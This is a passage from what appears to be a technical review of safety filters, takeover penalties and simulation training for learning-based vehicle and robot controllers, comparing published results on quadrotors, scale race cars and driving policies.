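However, the method takes a lot of time and data. Retraining the filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for the walking robot. Eisele and colleagues collected the initial data without safety constraints, over 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the robot.

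Disagreement between the networks would probably not reveal some changes in dynamics. If a familiar road becomes icy, all seven networks may still predict dry-road grip, and the error would appear only when the car failed to move as predicted. Eisele and colleagues did not change the dynamics in their tests, and they did not compare the policy's graded penalty with a flag or with no penalty.

### Error bounds for a filter learned from data

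A filter does not always need a motion model. In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a function that directly estimates whether a proposed action is acceptable in a given state. An ordinary barrier filter must first predict the next state, so errors in its motion model and barrier function could add up.

For two versions of their method, He and colleagues prove how much extra margin the learning error requires. One of these learns from an existing safe controller. If the learned functions break the required conditions by at most $\varepsilon$, engineers must tighten the safety constraints by

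$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the existing controller moves the system away from danger faster. In a simulated vehicle task, $\varepsilon$ was 0.083 and $\beta$ was 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.18. He and colleagues used 0.2. If $\beta$ were 0.9, the same error would require a margin of 1.66, which would leave little room to drive because the vehicle's position could range only 2.6 units either side of the centre.

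They then compared their filter with one that used a learned motion model, starting the vehicle from 141 positions among four obstacles. Across four controllers, their filter kept the vehicle safe in 96–100% of runs, compared with 79–89% for the other filter. The error bounds do not cover these results, because this comparison used a third version, trained by reinforcement learning.

This result is again about the filter, since He and colleagues attached it to controllers that were already trained. They did not change the vehicle between training and testing. If its tyres or load changed, the measured $\varepsilon$ would no longer apply, and the filter would need new data. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data inevitably breaks safety constraints, so they suggest using a simulator. The simulator would then have to model the new tyres or load accurately.

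### A margin calibrated on the wrong policy

A filter can become inaccurate even if the road, the traffic and the vehicle all stay the same, because the policy changes as it learns. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found this with Koopman models, which add extra features to the description of the state so that simple linear equations can approximate the system's motion. Their filter requires the predicted value of the barrier function at the next step to satisfy

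$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\eta)\,h + \rho$$

where $\eta$ limits how fast $h$ may fall and the margin $\rho$ allows for prediction error. They set $\rho$ to cover 95% of the errors on data from the policy that had collected the training data. On policies later trained by reinforcement learning, it covered the error in as few as 3% of steps for simulated quadrotors, and 0.2% for a simulated running robot.

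The cause was a lack of variety in the data. If a driver always brakes when the gap is short, a record of that driving can't separate the effect of braking from the effect of a short gap. In the quadrotor data, only about 3% of the variation in the commands was independent of the state. One resulting model had the wrong sign for the effect of one of the four motors. A filter using that model could correct the motor in the wrong direction, and a graded penalty would then teach the policy to make the same mistake.

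Recalculating the margins for a new policy restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, leaving the motors little power to satisfy them. Adding larger random variations to the original commands worked better. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, this raised coverage from 17–52% to 83–98% for the policies that differed most from the one used to collect the data. For a car, this would mean deliberately varying the steering and braking for a period, which is better suited to a test track than to a public road.

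The models for the walking and running robots remained poor, so Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also adjusted the margin during training:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + k\,(0.95 - c)$$

Here $k$ is a small step size, and $c$ is 1 if the margin covered the latest prediction error and 0 otherwise. Each success shrinks the margin slightly and each miss enlarges it by 19 times as much, so the margin settles at a size that covers about 95% of errors. With a fixed margin, the walking robot broke its speed limit in 31.9% of steps and the running robot in 72.3%. With the adaptive margin, the figures were 2.4% and 0.0%.

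Unlike disagreement between networks, this rule compares predictions with what happened, so it could also respond to a change such as ice. But changing the margin also changes the penalty. In the car-following example, adding a margin of 2 m/s to the barrier condition would move the limit from −1.25 to −1.75 m/s². The correction for braking at 1 m/s² would triple, from 0.25 to 0.75 m/s², even though the policy's behavior had not changed.

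### Heavier quadrotors and wider margins

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also changed the quadrotor after training. The table gives the share of episodes in which the quadrotor broke a limit that the filter enforces. The first figure in each cell is for policies trained and tested with the filter and a graded correction penalty. The second is for policies trained with a penalty for breaking limits and no filter.

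| Change | 2D tracking | 3D hovering | 3D tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Commands delayed by one step | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 5% heavier | 11% / 8% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 73% |
| 5% lighter | 0% / 0% | 26% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Constant downward force | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 16% |

The filtered policies performed better under the downward force and worse under the changes in weight. The comparison doesn't show which form of penalty helps policies adapt better, because the two groups differed in both the filter and the penalty, and neither group continued learning after the change.

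An extra 5% of weight is a large change for these quadrotors because their thrust could vary by only 10% above or below the level needed to hover. To check whether the learned model caused the failures, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron replaced it with the simulator's own equations. The heavier 3D quadrotor still failed every time, although failures with the lighter one fell from 26% to 4% in the hovering task. These equations described the original quadrotor, so the test shows that an accurate model of the old vehicle is not enough, but not how a filter with the correct weight would have performed.

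Widening the margin helped considerably. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron kept each policy fixed and tested a series of margins, from eight times the original down to zero, on 300 new episodes each. Every episode used either the normal quadrotor or one of five changed versions. A margin passed if at most 8 of its 300 episodes were unsafe, and testing stopped at the first margin that failed. If a margin passes, there is at most a 5% chance that its true failure rate exceeds 5%.

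For the 3D quadrotors, the margins chosen this way reduced unsafe episodes from 19.3% to 1.0% across the mixture. With the extra weight, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 100% to between 0% and 16%, so the quadrotors had enough thrust to stay safe in most of these episodes if the filter acted earlier. The improvement came entirely from the filter. The guarantee applies only to the mixture of conditions tested.

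### Giving the policy a prediction of danger

Safety information can also reach the policy as an input. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses a neural network to predict how many steps remain before the car collides or leaves the road. The policy receives this prediction alongside its sensor readings, and no filter overrides its actions.

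Each training label is the number of steps until a yes-or-no event, such as a crash. If the car crashes at step 100, the state at step 80 is labeled 20 and the state at step 95 is labeled 5. The network predicts a probability for each range of labels up to 60 steps. This turns a record of crashes into a graded measure of danger, but the measure describes the current state, not the proposed action.

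Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained policies on scenarios from one driving dataset and tested them on another without further training. The Waymo scenarios averaged 85 vehicles and the nuPlan scenarios 52. For each of five algorithms that maximise reward while limiting safety costs, the table shows results for policies without the predictions, then with them. Each collision or departure from the road adds to the cost, and success means reaching the destination.

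| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | nuPlan to Waymo: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 / 2.63 | 76% / 72% | 2.13 / 0.86 | 79% / 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 / 1.45 | 75% / 60% | 2.85 / 1.61 | 65% / 49% |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 / 5.43 | 42% / 69% | 9.70 / 3.25 | 56% / 65% |
| OnCRPO | 7.61 / 3.81 | 90% / 71% | 2.50 / 4.56 | 75% / 77% |
| P3O | 2.22 / 2.68 | 74% / 92% | 3.23 / 1.79 | 75% / 56% |

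Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the predictions improve generalisation in several cases, but the results are mixed. The predictions lowered the cost in six of the ten comparisons and raised the success rate in five. They did both in only two, where the policy moved from Waymo to nuPlan. In most of the others, the policy either drove more safely but reached its destination less often, or the reverse.

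Without predictions, the CPO policy trained on Waymo had a lower cost on nuPlan than the one trained on nuPlan itself (2.13 compared with 3.26), and the same success rate. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that results like this are due to the greater variety of the Waymo scenarios.

The predictions helped more clearly with sensor noise. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the simulated lidar readings, the cost of the ordinary CPO policy rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With the predictions, it stayed below 3 at every level they tested.

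These results measure how well a fixed policy performs in new conditions without a filter. They don't compare forms of feedback. If training continued on the new roads, the network could learn about an unfamiliar danger only from drives that ended in a collision or off the road.

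## Training on real vehicles

When a learner drives a real car, someone or something must be able to take over before it crashes, and the simplest option is a person in the driving seat. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used a human safety driver while training a learner to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road in a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle.

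The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was proportional to the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then steered the car back to the centre of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy, which took about 25 seconds.

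A takeover had no separate penalty, but the policy lost the reward it would have earned by driving on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loss equalled about ten steps of reward at the current speed, however dangerous the mistake, so the signal was binary.

This feedback was enough for this task. A policy that learned directly from the camera's pixels trained for 35 episodes over 37 minutes, then needed one takeover on the test drive. A version that first compressed each image into a short list of numbers trained for 11 episodes over 15 minutes, covering less than 200 metres, then drove the whole road without a takeover. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed would have needed a takeover every 23 metres. These figures are for the best run of each version, and Kendall and colleagues had already tuned the learning algorithm in a simulator.

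They also found in the simulator that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. On the road, they compromised on exploration noise, because wider variation covers more actions but makes the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate. A binary signal depends on this variation to show which actions are better, so using one makes the safety driver's job harder.

Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so the training signal weakens. Grading the takeovers would not solve this, because a correction penalty is also zero when nobody corrects the car.

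### Learning more from a takeover

Ending the episode discards much of the information available from the safety driver. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning, which also uses the driver's actions and the periods when the driver does nothing. The method treats the current state and action as good enough while the driver leaves the car alone. When the driver takes over, it treats the state as bad and the driver's actions as a nearly optimal way to recover.

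The method turns these judgements into constraints on the learned value function, so that the function separates good-enough driving from the rest. It does not find the best action in every state, which would require asking the expert about each one. In a driving task, both in simulation and on a real robot, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth.

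The expert's takeover is still a yes-or-no judgement, but the learner learns how to improve from the expert's recovery. Similarly, the action a safety filter executes can show the learner what to do, even without a penalty.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, added a graded cost to human takeovers. Their method, HACO, compares the policy's action $a_{\text{policy}}$ with the human's action $a_{\text{human}}$:

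$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{policy}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{policy}} \rVert\, \lVert a_{\text{human}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as arrows in the plane of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover and trains a separate critic to predict the total cost of future takeovers.

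This measure ignores how long the arrows are. If the policy brakes very gently and the human brakes as hard as possible, and neither steers, the penalty is zero. In the car-following example, where acceleration is the only control, the penalty could only be 0 or 2, which makes it a binary flag. It is graded only when the car also steers.

Li, Peng and Zhou tested HACO in driving simulators because a physical experiment would have put human subjects at risk. One person at a steering wheel supervised the policy for about 50 minutes and controlled the car for 28% of the steps. The policy received no reward for progress, but was trained to value the human's actions above its own during takeovers and to avoid takeovers. The table shows how often the trained policy reached its destination without human help in 50 unfamiliar scenes.

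| Takeover cost in training | Success rate | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by the angle between the actions | 83% | Drove cautiously, often giving way |
| Constant cost of 1 | 0% | Stayed at the starting point |
| None | 0% | Drove towards the road boundary |
| Graded, with rarer and longer takeovers | 40% | – |

The first two rows compare a graded penalty directly with a constant one in driving, which none of the filter studies did. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute the result to human reaction delay. By the time a person reacts to a mistake, the policy may already be correcting it, and a constant penalty then punishes the correction. A graded penalty is small in this case because the policy and the human are acting almost identically.

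An automatic filter checks each proposal before the car executes it, so it does not mislabel actions in this way. HACO's strongest argument for grading therefore applies more to human takeovers than to filters. The comparison also includes only one run with the constant penalty. If that penalty was too large, parking could have been the best choice, because a parked car never triggers a takeover and there was no reward for progress, and a smaller constant might have worked.

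HACO drives cautiously for a different reason. The human usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the policy learned to drive slowly. A filter that brakes at every danger could have the same effect on a policy that learns from executed actions.

### Automatic overrides on small cars

Scale cars let researchers replace the safety driver with an automatic override at little risk. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a scale car from a random starting policy without a crash. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained one to race at more than three times that speed. The table compares both with the Twizy.

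| | Kendall and colleagues | Evans and colleagues | Hildisch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Full-sized two-seater | 1:10-scale car | 1:10-scale car |
| Speed | Up to 2.8 m/s | 2 m/s | Over 6.5 m/s |
| Training time | 15–37 minutes | 10 minutes | 20–33 minutes |
| Override | Human driver | Steers towards the centre line | Hands control to a conventional controller |
| Signal to the learner | Episode ends | Episode ends, with a penalty of 1 | Episode ends, with a fixed penalty |
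| Result | Drove 250 m without a takeover | Completed laps without the override | Average lap 9% faster than the conventional controller |

Evans and colleagues' override, which they call a supervisor, calculates a safe set before training begins. It divides the track into squares 2.5 cm wide and the car's heading into 41 segments. It starts with $K_0$, the set of all positions and headings on the track, and repeatedly removes the states from which the car cannot stay in the set:

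$$K_{i+1} = \{x \in K_i : f(x, \delta) \in K_i \text{ for some steering angle } \delta\}$$

Here $f$ predicts the car's next state. At 2 m/s, with ten decisions a second, the car moves 20 cm per step. If it is heading straight at a wall 5 cm away, every steering angle takes it off the track, so the first pass removes that state. The second pass removes states that can lead only to those removed in the first. The passes repeat until there are no more states to remove. Every remaining state then has at least one steering angle that leads to another safe state.

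During training, the supervisor predicts where the proposed steering angle would take the car. If the result is outside the safe set, a simple path-following controller steers towards the centre line instead. This replacement can be far from the nearest safe angle, so its distance from the proposal would have been a poor measure of severity. The learner receives only a penalty of 1, and the episode ends.

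There is no other reward, so the policy's return depends only on how long it drives before the next override. With discount factor $\gamma$, an override after $k$ more steps gives a return of $-\gamma^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. Unlike a policy that loses reward at every step, this one has no incentive to end the episode early.

The car drove two laps, about 800 steps, stopping after every 20 steps to update its policy. Overrides were frequent at first but rare after about 400 steps, even though the algorithm, TD3, follows the critic's slope and a binary flag gives the critic no slope among rejected proposals. The missing slope was probably only a mild problem in this task because the policy controlled only the steering, and many steering angles pass the filter near the middle of the track. The critic could also learn higher values for accepted angles that kept the car away from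 the next override.

The trained policy then drove without the supervisor. On the real training track it averaged 32.5 seconds per lap, compared with 35.5 seconds for a policy trained in simulation for 30,000 steps. It also steered more smoothly, with an average steering angle of 0.06 radians compared with 0.22.

Evans and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the real car. However, the two policies also had different rewards, and the difference in steering was just as clear in simulation (0.03 radians compared with 0.30). Much of the smoother driving may therefore come from the supervisor and its reward rather than the real-world data.

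In their separate simulation tests, policies trained with the supervisor and its unsafe flag drove better without the supervisor than policies that had never had one. On a scaled map of the Monaco circuit, they completed 95% of laps alone, compared with 70% for policies trained by crashing and restarting. The flag did not remove the need for a filter, since these policies still failed on 5% of laps.

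A constant speed simplified the task because the policy could not avoid overrides by slowing down or stopping. Evans (2023) reports in the doctoral thesis *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* that policies trained with the supervisor in simulation chose conservative speeds when they also controlled the speed. Evans validated the method on the physical car only at constant speed.

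### A limit that loosens with good driving

Hildisch and colleagues limited the policy to adjusting the commands of a conventional racing controller. The policy could add up to 0.15 radians of steering in either direction, and could lower the speed by up to 0.5 m/s or raise it by up to 2 m/s. It therefore started from competent driving instead of random steering.

Their safety filter monitors the car's heading rather than checking proposed actions, and intervenes if the car points too far from the planned racing line. The conventional controller then drives alone until the car is aligned again, after which a new episode begins. Crossing the track boundary also ends the episode. The boundary is a virtual line with a run-off area beyond it, and the heading limit makes the car less likely to cross that area pointing at a physical barrier.

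During training, the limit loosens by a fixed amount after each completed lap and tightens by the same amount after each boundary violation. The policy has to stay close to the racing line at first, but later has more freedom to find a faster one.

This rule suits a track with room for mistakes. A clean lap loosens the limit as much as a violation tightens it, so the limit can keep rising until violations are as common as clean laps, or until it is so loose that it rarely matters. A public road would need a rule that tightened the limit far more after a failure than it loosened it after a success. Changing the limit also leaves penalties computed under earlier limits in the training data, just as updating the filter's model leaves penalties from the earlier model.

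The learner earns reward for progress and receives the same penalty for every filter intervention or boundary violation. Hildisch and colleagues then spread this penalty over the preceding steps, with shares that shrink linearly the further back a step is. Over five steps, the shares would be 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The penalty therefore depends on how soon the failure followed an action, but not on how severe the failure was. In simulation, spreading the penalty did not significantly improve the average lap time, although it made the results more consistent between runs.

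After one battery charge of training, the average lap on the main track fell from 10.50 to 9.56 seconds, and the best lap from 10.41 to 9.26. A policy that drove without help from the conventional controller was slower after 29 minutes, averaging 12.33 seconds, but reached 9.97 after 82 minutes.

The extra speed came with some loss of reliability. Three separately trained policies each drove until it had completed 20 clean laps. Together they crossed the boundary twice on the main track and six times on another, mostly by clipping corners. The conventional controller never crossed it on either track. Hildisch and colleagues suggest that a filter with a model of the car, like the supervisor or the predictive racing filter, could reduce violations during training.

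The researchers also moved the three policies from the main track to the other one. Without further training, one policy beat the conventional controller there. The researchers stopped testing the other two because they left the track so often. After training on the new track for one more battery charge, all three drove it reliably, with an average lap of 7.93 seconds and four boundary violations. Policies trained only on that track averaged 7.97 seconds with six violations.

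In this case, a policy adapted to new conditions behind an override, with a fixed penalty as feedback, so adaptation does not require a graded signal, at least when a conventional controller does most of the driving. The case does not show whether the policy would have adapted in less than a full battery charge with a graded penalty.

None of these vehicles learned from a graded penalty supplied by an automatic filter. HACO used a graded penalty, but a human did the overriding and the training took place in simulation. The small drones in the study of penalty weights flew in the real world only after their training had finished.

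### What a public road adds

The scale cars raced alone on mapped tracks, and the Twizy drove on a private road with a speed limit of 10 km/h. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s on a public road has more than 150 times the kinetic energy of the Twizy at that limit, and the people around it have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

On a public road, the filter also has to work from worse information. It has to detect the vehicles around it and may miss one, whereas Evans and colleagues' supervisor looks up the car's position in a safe set calculated from a map of the track.

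Delay matters more at higher speeds. In the car-following example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 5 metres of spare distance when the leader brakes at 5 m/s². If sensing and computation take 0.2 seconds and the car holds its speed in the meantime, it loses 4 of those 5 metres. A scale car travelling at 2 m/s moves 40 cm in the same time.

Other road users can also make an override dangerous. Suppose the filter wrongly detects an obstacle and brakes to a standstill from 20 m/s. A vehicle is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if both vehicles can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. On an empty track, the same false alarm would cause a delay of only a few seconds.

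A human safety driver does not fully solve this problem. Spencer and colleagues note that people sharing control with a machine are sensitive to delay and timing, and that switching control back and forth at the machine's request can make the vehicle unstable. Their method lets the human choose when to take over, which reduces but does not remove the need for constant alertness.

Continual learning also makes it harder to approve a car for road tests. Engineers or a regulator can examine a fixed policy before it drives, but the policy controlling Hildisch and colleagues' car changed once a second, so any assessment would soon have been out of date. A filter that stays fixed during training is easier to assess, which is another reason to base the safety case on the filter.

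### Fewer overrides with the same guarantee

Feedback can still make real-world training safer by reducing how often the car needs the override. Suppose the override fails once in every 10,000 uses. If the policy triggers it once every 10 km, the override will fail once every 100,000 km on average. If better feedback means the policy triggers it only once every 100 km, it will fail once every million km.

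The benefit would probably be smaller than this tenfold improvement. Feedback helps the policy avoid repeated mistakes, such as following too closely, which a filter can usually correct easily. A larger share of the remaining overrides would then involve sudden events, such as another vehicle cutting in, where the filter is more likely to fail. Feedback also cannot prevent failures in which the filter accepts an unsafe action, because the learner then receives no penalty.

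On a real vehicle, a graded penalty may also reduce the size of the filter's corrections before it reduces their number, and smaller corrections are less likely to surprise a following driver. This benefit depends on the filter making the smallest safe correction. If the filter always brakes fully, the car jerks as hard after a minor mistake as after a serious one.

Neither form of penalty changes what the filter can guarantee. A policy that has not needed an override for a week may still propose an unsafe action in a new situation, so the filter must be able to override it.

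### Virtual traffic around a real car

Engineers can avoid some of these dangers by surrounding a real car with simulated traffic, an approach known as vehicle-in-virtual-environment testing. The car drives in a large empty area while a computer tracks its movement and adds virtual vehicles to the information the policy receives. If the virtual car ahead brakes, the real car has to brake too, and its response depends on its actual tyres, brakes and delays.

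Because hitting a virtual lorry damages nothing, a designer could let some virtual collisions happen to give the learner the dangerous examples that a filter normally keeps out of its data. The car would still need a physical override to keep it inside the test area. The same set-up would suit a comparison of binary flags and graded penalties, since one car could face an identical cut-in many times, with a flag in some training runs and a penalty in others.

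The virtual road users are only as realistic as the model that controls them, and they may not cause the same camera or lidar errors as real ones. The method also cannot run faster than real time. At 20 m/s, one car covers 72 km in an hour, which is useful for fine-tuning but far too little for training from scratch that needs years of driving.

### Training wholly in simulation

Developers use simulators to get that much experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving among copies of itself. The simulator, Gigaflow, simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

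*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that trained in simulation and then drove in real traffic. The simulator ran 196,608 scenes at once for about 21 hours. Each scene started from a recorded traffic situation. If every update used one full run of each scene, the policy gathered about 330 years of experience.

No filter overrides the policy during this training. The reward combines a binary signal with a graded one:

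$$r = e + (1-d)\left(g + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_k\right)$$

The term $e$ is a penalty for a serious safety event, which ends the run and sets $d$ to 1. The term $g$ is a single bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure safety, rule-following and comfort. The formula multiplies them, so a score of 0.5 on one halves the reward for that step, and good scores on the others cannot make up for it. A full run has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns 1 point in total from these scores.

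When the policy drives, an optional search can replace its chosen action. The search simulates up to 64 candidate actions for one second each and switches only if another action scores better by a set margin. It resembles a predictive safety filter, but it selects for higher expected return and does not guarantee a safe continuation. On six sets of benchmark tests, the search raised the average score from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100.

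For use in real cars, Xiaomi trained the policy on the company's own driving logs. The policy also controlled some of the surrounding vehicles in the simulator, because rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do. The training included imperfect output from the cars' perception systems and random variations in the simulation. A small fleet then used the policy in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. These drives show that the policy can transfer to real cars, but *DriveZero* reports no distances or takeover rates from which to judge its safety.

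Random variation in the training simulator can determine whether a policy transfers at all. Sisask and colleagues, who ultimately want to deploy their policies on a real car in Tartu, varied how strongly each simulated vehicle responded to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the policy these values as input. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in another simulator, CARLA, and made no meaningful progress there.

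A policy could also learn basic driving in simulation and then adjust to a particular car with a filter checking its actions. Most of its proposed actions would probably pass the filter from the start, so a binary flag might be enough feedback, unless the real car differed so much from the simulated one that the policy's usual actions fell well outside the filter's limit.
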